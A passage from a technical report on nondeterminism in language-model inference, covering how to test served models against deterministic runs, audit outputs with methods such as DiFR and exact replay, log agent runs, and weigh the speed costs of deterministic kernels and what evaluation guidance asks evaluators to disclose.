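| 2,150 | 115 | 100 | 0.7 points (−0.4 to 1.8) | Equivalent within 2 points |
| 2,150 | 125 | 90 | 1.6 points (0.5 to 2.7) | Equivalence not shown; the served model is probably somewhat worse |
| 300 | 15 | 15 | 0 points (−3.0 to 3.0) | Equivalence not shown; too few requests |

The modes disagreed on 10% of requests in all three cases, so the disagreement rate alone can't show whether a deterministic mode measures the model people use. In the 300-request test, the flips cancelled out, but the interval is too wide to rule out a difference of 2 points.

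An evaluator with only 430 suitable requests could draw five answers to each request in each mode and calculate the error from the within-request variance. This gives similar precision, but the conclusion covers only those 430 requests.

A margin of 2 points is far too wide for rare behaviour. If the deterministic mode gives harmful answers 1% of the time, the served model could do so almost three times as often and still fall within the margin. With a margin of half a point and a 1% chance of a harmful answer on every request, the same formula gives a sample size of about 6,800 requests in each mode.

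The timing of the sample also matters. Anthropic's routing error grew twentyfold from early to late August, so a test on 5 August would have been a poor guide to service on 31 August. Even at the peak, the assumed 10-point loss on misrouted requests would have lowered the average by less than the 2-point margin. An evaluator should therefore spread the as-served requests over different times and platforms, repeat the test after updates, and check for clusters of failures as well as measuring the average.

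Two modes can have the same rate of harmful answers and still produce different text. *DiFR* describes Model Equality Testing, a method by Gao and colleagues that compares a sample of a service's texts with texts from a trusted copy of the model. It doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, so outsiders can use it on any service if they have a trusted copy. For a closed model, only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can supply the deterministic outputs for either comparison.

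## What auditing and exact replay require

Evaluators need many answers to estimate a rate, but sometimes a single answer matters. A model may have given someone dangerous instructions, or a developer may dispute one item in a published test. An investigator might want to prove what the system returned, check that the stated model produced it, or reproduce it for study. Bitwise determinism is irrelevant to proving what the system returned. It makes checking the model more precise, and only some kinds of study depend on it.

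### Proving what the system returned

A preserved log is enough to show what a user received. Rerunning the model can't replace the log, because the rerun may give a harmless answer even if the original was harmful. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to software projects that use language models. To trace why a project adopted a result, its staff need a linked record of the inputs, tool calls, checks and outcome, but the model doesn't have to produce the same output again.

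An ordinary log is weak evidence because people with access can edit it. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that adds a digital signature, a timestamp and an append-only log. The signature ties the record to whoever holds the key, the timestamp shows that the record existed by a certain time, and the append-only log exposes later changes.

These safeguards can't ensure that a record is accurate. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes test software that logged a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although its requests used the provider's default. A signature on that log would still have been valid. To learn how the system produced an answer, an auditor has to check the computation.

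### Checking the model with a shared seed

If the log names an open-weight model, an auditor can feed the prompt and the recorded answer into a trusted copy of that model and compute which token the copy would have chosen at each position. The copy processes all the positions in one pass, which is often three to five times faster per token than generating text, according to *DiFR*.

Sampling complicates the comparison because an honest server will sometimes pick an unlikely token. The main method in *DiFR* (November 2025) solves this by having the auditor use the same random seed as the server. vLLM and most other modern engines sample by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's logit and choosing the token with the highest total. This selects each token with its softmax probability.

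If token *i* has the logit ℓ_i and the seed gives it the random number g_i, its total at temperature T is

z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i.

Let t̂ be the token with the highest total in the auditor's copy and t* the token in the record. The divergence at that position is

δ = z_t̂ − z_t*.

It is zero when the tokens match and grows as the recorded token falls further behind. *DiFR* caps very large values so a few outliers can't dominate the average.

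In the earlier near tie between "know" and "have", suppose the server computed logits of 20.125 and 20, and the seed supplies random numbers of 0.3 and 0.4. At temperature 1 the totals are 20.425 and 20.4, so the server outputs "know". The auditor's copy rounds differently and gives both words a logit of 20, so "have" wins by 20.4 to 20.3 and δ is only 0.1. If the server had run another model and picked a word whose total in the auditor's copy is 17.3, δ would be 3.1.

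In most of the honest setups that *DiFR* tested, over 98% of tokens matched. But the match rate is a crude measure, because models are often almost certain of the next token. Models with weights compressed to 4 bits still matched on 92% to 93% of tokens, and servers using the wrong seed matched on 76% to 85%. The method therefore averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

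For the 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, 300 tokens gave an AUC of 0.9993. AUC is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered model scores higher than a batch from an honest one. It covers every alarm threshold, including ones that would flag many honest operators. When *DiFR* counts only thresholds with less than 1% false alarms, the figure is 0.977 for 300 tokens, where 0.5 is guesswork, and reaches 1.0 at 1,000 tokens. Subtler changes need more tokens. Storing the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers took between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens to detect reliably at that false-alarm rate.

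The 300 tokens were selected at random from many answers, so the result applies to a service and not to one disputed answer of that length, which may contain long predictable stretches that any version of the model would have written. Text typed by a person would probably stand out within far fewer tokens, because many of its words would have totals far below the winner's.

*DiFR* offers a more sensitive test for single answers. While generating the text, the server compresses the model's internal activity at some tokens into a few numbers and saves them as a fingerprint, which the auditor later recomputes. Two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9997. But the operator has to save the fingerprints during generation, and they show only that the stated model processed the words, not that its own sampling chose them.

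### What mismatched hardware does to the check

The auditor's hardware and software may differ from the server's, and the extra rounding differences can look like a changed model. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the auditor used vLLM on an NVIDIA H200:

| Server under test | Tokens that match | Average δ | δ exceeded by 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, same setup as the auditor | almost 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
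| Honest, on an A100 GPU | 97% | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Honest, with Hugging Face software | 95% | 0.06 | 2.26 |
| 8-bit working memory | 96% | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 1.35 |

The honest A100 server looked about as suspicious as one with 8-bit working memory, and the honest Hugging Face server had a slightly higher average divergence than the 4-bit model. *DiFR* leaves the Hugging Face runs out of its main baseline and argues that users must decide whether to accept such a difference as noise. That is reasonable, but it means the auditor and operator have to agree on acceptable software before the test, much as they would for exact checking. This problem did not arise with the two 8-billion-parameter models, where about 99% of tokens matched in every honest setup.

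When the honest baseline for Qwen3-30B-A3B included several vLLM setups on both types of GPU, the method could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the stated 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. With matched hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough. Hardware also affects how much data fingerprints require. To detect 8-bit working memory with an AUC of 0.999, an H200 server had to save about 0.3 bytes per token, while an A100 server had to save 7.25 bytes.

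*DiFR* also tested the method on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts each. The services did not have to cooperate, because greedy decoding needs no seed. Two had scores consistent with the number formats they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of these used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. A high score is therefore evidence of a different setup, not necessarily a worse one. A greedy test covers only greedy requests, and an outsider can't run it without the weights.

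### Exact replay on ordinary engines

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a situation with much less trust, in which rival countries check each other's claims about AI computing. Any tolerance for noise would leave room for doubt, so the auditor should compare bits. The experiments used unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software without any deterministic settings. Repeated runs gave identical results as long as the conditions stayed the same, so an auditor can replay a computation with these records:

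- the type of accelerator;
- the exact weights, in the number format that the server used;
- the parallel layout, both for reading the prompt and for generating the answer;
- the software versions and any custom kernels;
- the batch size at every step.

If the server reads some users' prompts in the same pass that generates other users' answers, the operator also has to record each request's stage and length. The content of the other requests made no difference in Cankaya's tests, so an auditor should be able to fill the rest of the batch with dummy text, and the operator need not hand over other people's conversations.

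The list covers only the arithmetic. Replaying a sampled answer also requires the prompt, the seed and the sampling settings. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) adds the state of the engine's cache, because reusing earlier computation can change the generated text. Verma treats such records as necessary but not sufficient for exact replay. Even small omissions matter, since changing only the software for the attention step within one engine changed the text on 39% to 55% of prompts in Verma's tests.

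The hardware record can be slightly less specific. In Cankaya's tests, two versions of the A100 gave identical bits, and so did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. The A100 and the A40 gave different bits, even though NVIDIA sells them as the same generation.

Exact replay fails with the few integer-compression kernels that use atomic additions, which add partial totals in the order they arrive. That order depends on factors such as memory traffic and temperature, and nobody records it. One compressed copy of Qwen3 8B gave identical results across runs with one kernel but did not with another, so an operator can sometimes fix the problem by switching kernels. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only tested model that Cankaya classed as nondeterministic.

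An auditor may not own the right GPUs, so Cankaya wrote a program that imitates NVIDIA's arithmetic on an ordinary CPU, including the order in which the hardware adds numbers. GPUs also approximate functions such as exponentials, so the program looks up the GPU's exact outputs in stored tables. The table for exponentials takes up 4 gigabytes and covers every possible 32-bit input.

The emulator reproduced one type of layer in the small model Qwen3-4B bit for bit on four types of GPU. It matched all of the about 71 million values from an attention layer on an A100. But the tests of the complete model covered only one type of GPU and inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. On an H100 with 100-token inputs, NVIDIA's standard library used a proprietary kernel that the emulator doesn't imitate, and 37.9% of the values in one step were wrong. The emulator doesn't yet handle chips from other manufacturers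 or mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models. Cankaya expects that adding mixture-of-experts models will need no new kinds of arithmetic.

Replaying on a different type of GPU without emulation gives only an approximate check. When Cankaya used H100s to check work from A100s, a wrong compression format produced differences more than 20 times as large as the hardware noise, but a wrong batch size or number of GPUs was undetectable. Even on identical GPUs, the auditor could not detect a wrong batch size when feeding in the finished text in one pass, as *DiFR* does, because reading text and generating it use different kernels. An exact check of generated text therefore has to process the text token by token, which is slower.

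Exact replay can also extend to training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports bit-exact replay of stretches of fine-tuning for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on matching accelerators and software. This partly addresses Hatta's concern about where published weights come from.

### How many records to check

An auditor who wants to know whether an operator's records are generally accurate can replay a random sample. The chance of finding at least one false record follows the earlier formula for rare harmful answers, with p as the share of false records and k as the number replayed:

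P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1% of records are false, an auditor who replays 3,200 of them has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, because 0.999^3,200 is about 0.04. If only 0.01% are false, the same sample gives a 27% chance, and the auditor needs 32,000 replays for a 96% chance. As long as the total number of records is much larger than the sample, it barely affects these chances, so a service with ten times as many users needs no larger audit.

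Cankaya estimates the computation needed to replay exchanges that average 6,000 tokens, using a model with 100 billion parameters active per token. Replaying 3,200 exchanges takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, which three server CPUs could perform in a day. Imitating the GPU's order of addition would take at least ten times as much CPU time, so a few dozen CPUs is more realistic.

The formula assumes that every replay gives the right verdict, and exactness is most valuable for meeting that assumption. If the auditor applies a statistical check with a 1% false-alarm rate to each of the 3,200 records, it will flag about 32 honest records along with the three or so false ones, and the auditor can't tell them apart without further work. An exact check raises no false alarms from rounding if the recorded configuration is right. Pooling tokens from many records, as *DiFR* recommends, avoids most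 of the false alarms, but it is better suited to finding a change that affects the whole service than to finding a handful of false records.

A random sample of 3,200 records from a million has only a 0.3% chance of including a particular disputed answer, so the auditor has to replay that answer's record directly. Because nobody knows in advance which answer will be disputed, the operator has to keep the batch sizes for every answer.

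### Reproducing an answer for study

Researchers can often study why a model gave a harmful answer without an exact replay. They can feed the recorded text back into the model and examine its internal activity at each token, which will differ from the original only by rounding. If they instead generate the answer again from the prompt, a changed token early on may prevent the harmful text from appearing. To learn how often the model gives such an answer, they need many fresh samples.

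Exact replay is essential when the arithmetic itself may be faulty. One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 sometimes discarded the most probable token, but only at certain batch sizes. Engineers investigating a fault like that need the original kernels and batch size, because rerunning the request in a deterministic mode could replace the faulty code and make the symptom disappear.

A deterministic mode helps with exact replay only if it was on when the server produced the answer. The operator then doesn't have to record the batch size, but the auditor still needs the other records because, as *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) stresses, two deterministic implementations can produce different outputs.

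Batch-invariant kernels remove evidence that some audits could use. Their output doesn't depend on batch size, so an inspector checking how much work a data centre did can't use it to confirm the reported batch size. Cankaya suggests that rules could require operators to use kernels whose rounding depends on whatever the inspector needs to verify.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can show | Main limitation |
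|---|---|---|---|
| **Preserved log** | The full text, with protection against editing | What the system returned | Doesn't show which model produced the text |
| **Statistical check** (*DiFR*) | The text, weights, seed and sampling settings | Whether a service's output fits the stated model | Needs hundreds or thousands of tokens, and more if the hardware differs |
| **Recorded-configuration replay** (Cankaya) | The text, weights, seed, sampling settings, hardware type, software, parallel layout and every batch size | Whether one output matches bit for bit | Fails with atomic additions or incomplete records |
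| **Deterministic mode** | The text, weights, seed, sampling settings, hardware type, software and parallel layout | Whether one output matches bit for bit | Must have been on from the start, and can't confirm the batch size |

### Why agent runs need more records

Deterministic inference alone won't make an agent's run repeatable, because one changed tool result changes the next prompt. Chawla and Koul note that tools read data that may have changed since the original run, and that retries can change how many times a step runs.

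The test environment can also change, because it relies on outside software that keeps changing after the benchmark's release. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, lists this among the common defects of agent benchmarks. A slow machine can change the result too, by making a command time out. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, reset the time, processor and memory limits, which reduced the noise from timeouts and errors.

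The usual solution is to record the model's replies and play them back, as Chawla and Koul's system does. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a similar system that stores each reply under a hash of the request. If the replayed agent sends the same request, it gets the stored reply without a new model call. Clock times, random numbers and new identifiers have to come from the record too. In strict mode, the system compares the replay with the original event by event and stops at the first difference. In permissive mode, it makes a live call whenever a request has changed.

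Playback shows how the agent's software handled the replies, but it doesn't run the model, so it can't show which model produced them. An auditor can check that separately by applying the statistical or exact check to one recorded model call at a time. This doesn't require rebuilding the environment, because each recorded call has a complete prompt, including earlier tool results.

Playback also fails if the record is incomplete. Chawla and Koul warn that a recorded step is reliable only if its output depends entirely on its recorded input, which isn't true of a step that also reads an unrecorded value from a clock or a database. Their system detects when a step runs more or fewer times than before, but not when the steps run the same number of times in a different order.

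To find out what an agent would have done differently, an investigator has to run the agent again. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the tools return their current results, from a controlled replay in a frozen environment. For a controlled replay, the investigator needs a rule for handling requests that the agent didn't make in the original run, and has to reset the environment between attempts if the agent can change it.

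The investigator must also decide what counts as the same behaviour. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 simulated data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of them, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. In one case, involving a trade with a negative price, the agent quarantined the record in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a person in only one. If the dispute were about whether the agent had alerted anyone, a matching final decision would not resolve it.

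Records also have to preserve the links between events. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies. When the files were organized by stage and linked to each other, an AI auditor found all the evidence it had to look for, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. When the same files were in no particular order, the auditor found 43% of the evidence and could replay none of the decisions. The replays reused the model's saved proposals, so inference noise did not contribute to the failures.

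Logs can easily omit important data, as Khatchadourian's own did. Whenever an agent's decision changed between runs, the test software rewrote the log and left the list of tool results empty. Those are the cases in which an auditor would most want to see the tool results.

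## What determinism costs and who can obtain it

The simplest way to stop other people's requests from changing a model's answer is to process one request at a time. This leaves most of a GPU idle and may not be enough, since 4 of 200 verdicts still changed in tests by Xu and colleagues. Engineers have therefore looked for methods that keep batching. All of them need some control over the server, which customers of a closed model don't have.

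Papers report the performance loss from determinism in different units. A convenient common measure is the slowdown, which is the time a job takes with a deterministic method divided by the time it takes without it. If the method halves the number of tokens a server produces per second, the slowdown is 2.

### Fixing the order of addition

Batch-invariant kernels are hardest to write for attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, because its sums get longer as the text grows. Thinking Machines Lab divided each sum into pieces of a fixed size instead of choosing the size to suit the load. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, even if another division would be faster.

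The lab then timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, 2.1 times as long, and one with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, 1.6 times as long. The lab had made little effort to optimise either deterministic version.

Later that month, LMSYS reported that SGLang's deterministic mode had an average slowdown of 1.34x with the two faster of three attention kernels. At launch, the mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models or more than two GPUs, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In tests for *LLM-42*, the mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%, a slowdown of 1.3x to 1.6x.

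vLLM's mode can be much slower on large models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, measured throughput losses of up to 74% on three large open-weight models, a slowdown of 3.8. In one example with 32 requests, a single decoding step took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4, mostly because the matrix multiplications were slower.

*Vosti* found that existing deterministic modes also sometimes fail. The paper presents an engine with a machine-checked proof that batching, caching and prompt splitting can't change a request's logits. The engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, for 14,000 lines of engine code, and assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. In a simulated agent workload, the engine was 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's. It runs on only one GPU and doesn't support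 mixture-of-experts models.

Batch invariance doesn't guarantee identical results when the number of GPUs changes, because splitting a sum among four GPUs instead of two produces different partial totals. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* solves this by arranging the additions as a fixed tree. Four numbers are always added as (a + b) + (c + d), whether one GPU does all the work or two GPUs each compute one bracket.

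The paper tested this with 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. For each AIME'24 problem, ordinary inference with Qwen3-8B produced 12 different texts, batch-invariant kernels alone produced about 8, and the tree produced one. The total slowdown was a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. This method would suit an auditor who has fewer GPUs than the operator, although both would still need the same type of GPU.

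### DeepSeek's kernels

*DeepSeek-V4* gives the best reason to expect these costs to fall. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token.

DeepSeek wrote two attention kernels. One processes each text on a single core, which is efficient when there are enough texts to fill the GPU. When only a few are left over, the other spreads each text across several cores but adds the numbers in the same order. The engine can therefore use whichever kernel is faster without changing any bits. DeepSeek describes the remaining overhead for decoding as negligible, and reports that its matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual split-sum method in most major cases. It doesn't report a figure for the overall slowdown, so its "minimal" overhead can't be compared directly with the other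 figures.

An experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also suggests that the noise is a design choice. Operations that gave batch-dependent results on an NVIDIA GPU gave identical bits on an Apple chip, with the same shapes and number formats. They didn't compare speeds, so Apple's software may omit a speed optimisation that NVIDIA's uses.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes the kernels but doesn't say that the company's public service runs on them, and it gives customers no guarantee. Even if the service does use them, customers would also need a guarantee that stored and recomputed values match. DeepSeek stores earlier computations on disk to reuse for prompts with the same beginning, and recomputes part of them when needed.

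### More precise arithmetic

Running a model in FP32 makes token flips rare without fixing the order of addition. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that it takes roughly twice the memory and computation. LayerCast, the alternative from Yuan and colleagues, saves memory by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to FP32 for the multiplications.

On an older NVIDIA A6000 GPU, Chu and colleagues found that LayerCast slowed inference by a factor of 2.3 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and by about 4.5 to 4.7 for four models with 7 to 14 billion. An evaluator who only wants to remove the effect of batching is therefore usually better off with batch-invariant kernels, which are often faster and give exact results. But FP32 also shrinks differences between GPU types, which batch invariance doesn't address.

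### Keeping the fast kernels

*LLM-42* generates text with ordinary kernels and checks it afterwards. After a set number of tokens, such as 64, the engine runs them through the model again in a batch of fixed size, so the check always rounds in the same way. This takes much less time than generating the tokens. If the check picks the same tokens, the engine releases them to the user. Otherwise it keeps the text up to the first disagreement, takes the check's token there and regenerates the rest.

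An operator can switch determinism on for individual requests. In one test, a server handling 11 requests at once produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed determinism, SGLang's deterministic mode cut throughput to 415 tokens per second, because every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels. *LLM-42* kept it at 911.

Evaluators usually need determinism for every request, and the evidence on how fast *LLM-42* runs in that case conflicts. In the *LLM-42* paper's tests with Llama 3.1 8B, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads, but Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. The amount of discarded work may explain much of the difference. *LLM-42* had to regenerate 0.3% of tokens on chatbot conversations in its own tests, while Zhao and colleagues saw it discard 18% with Qwen3-8B and 45% with a mixture-of-experts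 model. They suggest that rounding can send a token to different sub-networks in such a model, which changes the calculation far more than a last-digit error does.

Chu and colleagues' method, MarginGate, saves work by checking a token only when the logit gap is below a threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, it checked 19% of steps and had a slowdown of 1.29×, compared with 1.65× for *LLM-42* in the same test. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it checked half of all steps and was slower than *LLM-42*, at 1.85× against 1.72×. Larger batches reduce the benefit. With 64 requests at once, the slowdown for Llama rose to 1.74×.

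MarginGate's weakness is that its threshold comes from trial and error. For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest noise Chu and colleagues measured implied that a threshold of 1.8 would be enough. But at 2.0 only 98.3% of texts matched the reference, and they had to raise the threshold to 4.0 to reach 100%. Their reported match rates are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests they tested 120 texts, too few for a perfect match rate to rule out a 2% failure rate. The method also works only with greedy decoding, and it reproduces the text but not the exact logits.

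CORUN, the system built by Zhao and colleagues, avoids checking. Most ordinary kernels produce the same bits for a request wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. CORUN therefore processes each prompt on its own, then generates text in batches of exactly 256, using dummy requests to fill any empty places. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's deterministic mode. It took 32.6 milliseconds for the decoding step in the earlier example, a 1.7-fold slowdown.

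Empty slots in a batch waste computation. With only one real request, CORUN became slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 slots. This matters little for a benchmark, because an evaluator can fill the slots by submitting thousands of questions together.

Zhao and colleagues tested determinism with 32 prompts per model and capped each answer at 8 tokens. At a typical flip rate of 0.5% per step, ordinary inference would produce only about one flip in a test that short. They also compared the probability of each chosen token, a much more sensitive test, and the probabilities matched exactly.

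### Training a model to avoid close calls

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead of the server. They fine-tuned small models, with up to about half a billion parameters, to prefer their first choice of token more strongly. The training loss was

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − g),

where L_CE is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token, g is the logit gap, λ sets the strength of the extra penalty and m is the gap they wanted. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured noise, since noise can lower the leading score and raise its rival's at the same time.

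On school mathematics problems, fine-tuning reduced token flips by 35% and the share of texts that diverged from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The model runs as fast as before. However, the remaining flips happened at the same logit gaps, so the training gives no guarantee against flips. Outside evaluators can't use this method because fine-tuning changes the model they are testing.

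### How the methods compare

All the exact guarantees below assume the same weights, GPU type and software version. All except the guarantee for tree-ordered sums also assume the same number of GPUs.

| Method | What repeats | Main limitation | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Batch-invariant kernels** (Thinking Machines Lab) | Exact bits | Early, largely unoptimised code | 2.1, then 1.6 |
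| **SGLang's mode** (LMSYS) | Exact bits in most tests | Depends on the model and attention kernel | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| **vLLM's mode** (measured by Zhao and colleagues) | Exact bits in most tests | Can be very slow on large models | Up to 3.8 |
| **Tree-ordered sums** | Exact bits, on 1 to 8 GPUs | Needs custom kernels | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| **FP32** (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) | Usually the text | No guarantee; twice the memory | About 2 |
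| **LayerCast** (measured by Chu and colleagues) | Usually the text | No guarantee | 2.3 to 4.7 |
| ***LLM-42*** (measured by Chu and colleagues) | The text of chosen requests | Discards work after each mismatch | 1.5 to 1.7; up to 2.2 in large batches |
| **MarginGate** | The text, in tests | Greedy decoding only; needs a tested threshold | 1.1 to 1.8; 1.7 in large batches |
| **CORUN** | Exact bits | Wasteful with few requests | 1.7 for one decoding step |
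| **Fine-tuning** | Nothing guaranteed | Changes the model and lowers accuracy | None |

These figures come from different models, GPUs and workloads, so small differences between rows mean little. The papers that report the largest slowdowns for existing modes also propose replacements for them, which creates an incentive to choose comparisons that make the existing modes look slow. An evaluator can measure the slowdown for a particular test by timing a few hundred requests in each mode.

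### What the same compute would buy in samples

If deterministic inference takes s times as long, an evaluator could use the same time to collect s times as many answers with ordinary inference. The standard error of an average of n independent answers is proportional to 1/√n, so the larger sample would divide it by √s. At s = 1.6, ordinary inference would give 60% more answers and a standard error 21% smaller.

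| Slowdown | Extra answers for the same compute | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 280% | 49% |
| 2 | 100% | 29% |
| 1.6 | 60% | 21% |
| 1.34 | 34% | 14% |
| 1.1 | 10% | 5% |
| 1.02 | 2% | 1% |

The last column shows the most that extra answers can reduce the standard error. Suppose a test has 500 questions with 5 answers each, and both of Miller's variances, B between questions and W within them, are 0.1. If determinism slows inference by a factor of 1.6, the evaluator could collect 3 more answers per question in the same time without it. Those extra answers would reduce the standard error from 0.63 to 0.50 percentage points, the full 21%, for a claim about those 500 questions, but only from 1.55 to 1.50, or 3%, for a claim about all similar questions.

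Inference may also be only part of the cost. If half the budget goes to human graders or test environments, inference that takes 1.6 times as long raises the total by 30%. Spending that extra money on ordinary inference instead would buy 30% more answers and reduce the standard error by at most 12%.

Determinism can save compute when the evaluator wants to trace a change. In the earlier example of an edit that broke three answers, finding the three took 5,000 answers with repeated runs and 1,000 with deterministic runs. At a slowdown of 1.6, those 1,000 take as much compute as 1,600 ordinary answers, about a third of the compute for repeated runs. Determinism would save compute at any slowdown below 5. This applies only to changes that don't alter the model's input or weights.

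The compute argument against determinism disappears as the slowdown factor approaches 1. At 1.02, even an evaluator who only wants a precise average gets a standard error just 1% larger on the same compute budget.

### What a customer of a closed model can get

An evaluator who has a model's weights can run it with any of the methods whose software supports it. The choice is narrower for large mixture-of-experts models. *Vosti*'s engine can't run them, but Zhao and colleagues tested CORUN on Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.

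The customer of a closed model can change only the settings that the provider offers. Four kinds of control are relevant:

| Control | What it can fix | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| **Temperature** | At zero, it removes the random choice of tokens | Rounding, and therefore close calls |
| **Seed** | The random numbers used for sampling | The probabilities to which the engine applies them |
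| **System fingerprint**, a label for the provider's current configuration | Nothing, but it can alert customers to an update | Anything the label doesn't cover, such as batch size |
| **Deterministic endpoint** | The whole output, under stated conditions | The output after a change in those conditions |

OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 and published a guide to using it to make outputs more consistent. Zhao and colleagues cite that guide, among other sources, to support the point that outputs can differ even with a fixed seed. Providers can change or withdraw such settings from one model to the next, so evaluators have to check the documentation for the exact model they are testing.

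A fingerprint would help most if it changed with every update to the weights, software or hardware. An evaluator could then discard comparisons between outputs from before and after an update. But a matching fingerprint can't prove that two requests were computed with the same arithmetic, because batch size can change at every token.

A useful promise of determinism would resemble the one Zhao and colleagues state for CORUN. The same prompt and seed give the same text regardless of which other requests are running or the order in which they arrive, as long as the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and number of GPUs stay the same. A commercial provider would also have to keep those conditions fixed or tell customers when they change. This is harder for a company that serves one model on several kinds of chip, because it would have to send every repeat of a request to the same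 kind of chip.

The slowdown from deterministic inference gives providers a reason not to offer it. With batch-invariant kernels, one customer who needs determinism can slow down everyone in the same batch, as the test with 11 requests showed. *LLM-42*'s per-request switch would let a provider charge only the customers who want determinism.

Customers can test a promise of determinism by sending the same request many times. If each repeat had at least a 5% chance of differing from the first answer, 59 repeats would all match less than 5% of the time. The answers should be long, because if each token had a 0.5% chance of changing, a 10-token answer would still match about 95% of the time. If the service reveals token probabilities, comparing those is a stricter test. The customer should also spread the requests over busy and quiet hours and check that the provider isn't returning a stored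 answer.

A developer could give a trusted evaluator access that ordinary customers don't get, such as a private server running in deterministic mode. Without such access, an outside evaluator can only repeat the requests and include the variation in the error bars.

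## What an evaluation should disclose

If one evaluator reports that a model gave harmful answers to 4% of requests and a second reports 5%, a reader needs to know how many answers each collected, what software each used, and whether either tried other settings first to interpret the difference. Evaluators who use deterministic inference still need to disclose this information, because the second evaluator can reproduce the first one's outputs bit for bit only by matching its configuration.

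### What official guidance asks for

None of the main guidance documents requires bitwise determinism. In the United States, NIST has drafted AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST doesn't appear to have finalised it by early December 2026.

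NIST's draft, as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), lists the "number of trials per test item" among its scoring settings and treats this mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It names the same two sources of variation as Miller and advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results".

The Princeton researchers think repeated runs should be "a fundamental protocol requirement rather than an optional parameter". They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task. An average score doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. If it does, a developer can work on those tasks, but if the failures vary between runs, the developer can't predict where they will occur. The researchers therefore want evaluators to report how much each task's result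 varies between runs, and not to present a single run as proof of reliable capability.

Five runs can reveal inconsistency but can't establish reliability, since an agent that completes a task 70% of the time has a 17% chance of completing it five times in a row. The evaluator also has to say whether the seeds differed, because five deterministic runs with the same seed in a fixed environment provide no more evidence than one.

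The most detailed official advice comes from *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. Britain's AI Security Institute announced it in July as the network's first such document, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide warns that "variance in outputs persists even at temperature zero" and gives batching by the provider as one cause. It recommends a statistical remedy, in which evaluators "run multiple trials per item to reduce uncertainty and quantify sampling variation" and report standard errors or confidence intervals.

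The guide also asks evaluators to justify their sampling settings. It names temperature, top-p and top-k (the last two exclude unlikely tokens), but not the seed. Evaluators should "document the provider used and any known serving details" for the inference software. They should keep full logs that include the model version, the settings and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the test code.

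These provisions would support a statistical comparison between two evaluations, but "any known serving details" is too vague to support an exact one. The guide covers mainly capability tests and excludes tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave, so it doesn't formally apply to most of the safety tests discussed here. A footnote says that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, but it doesn't specify whether that means identical outputs or consistent rates.

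### What evaluators leave out

*The Silent Hyperparameter*, the study that compared five inference engines, also surveyed what researchers disclose. A language model screened more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 and identified 9,018 whose authors had run open-weight models themselves. The study team checked a random sample of its decisions by hand.

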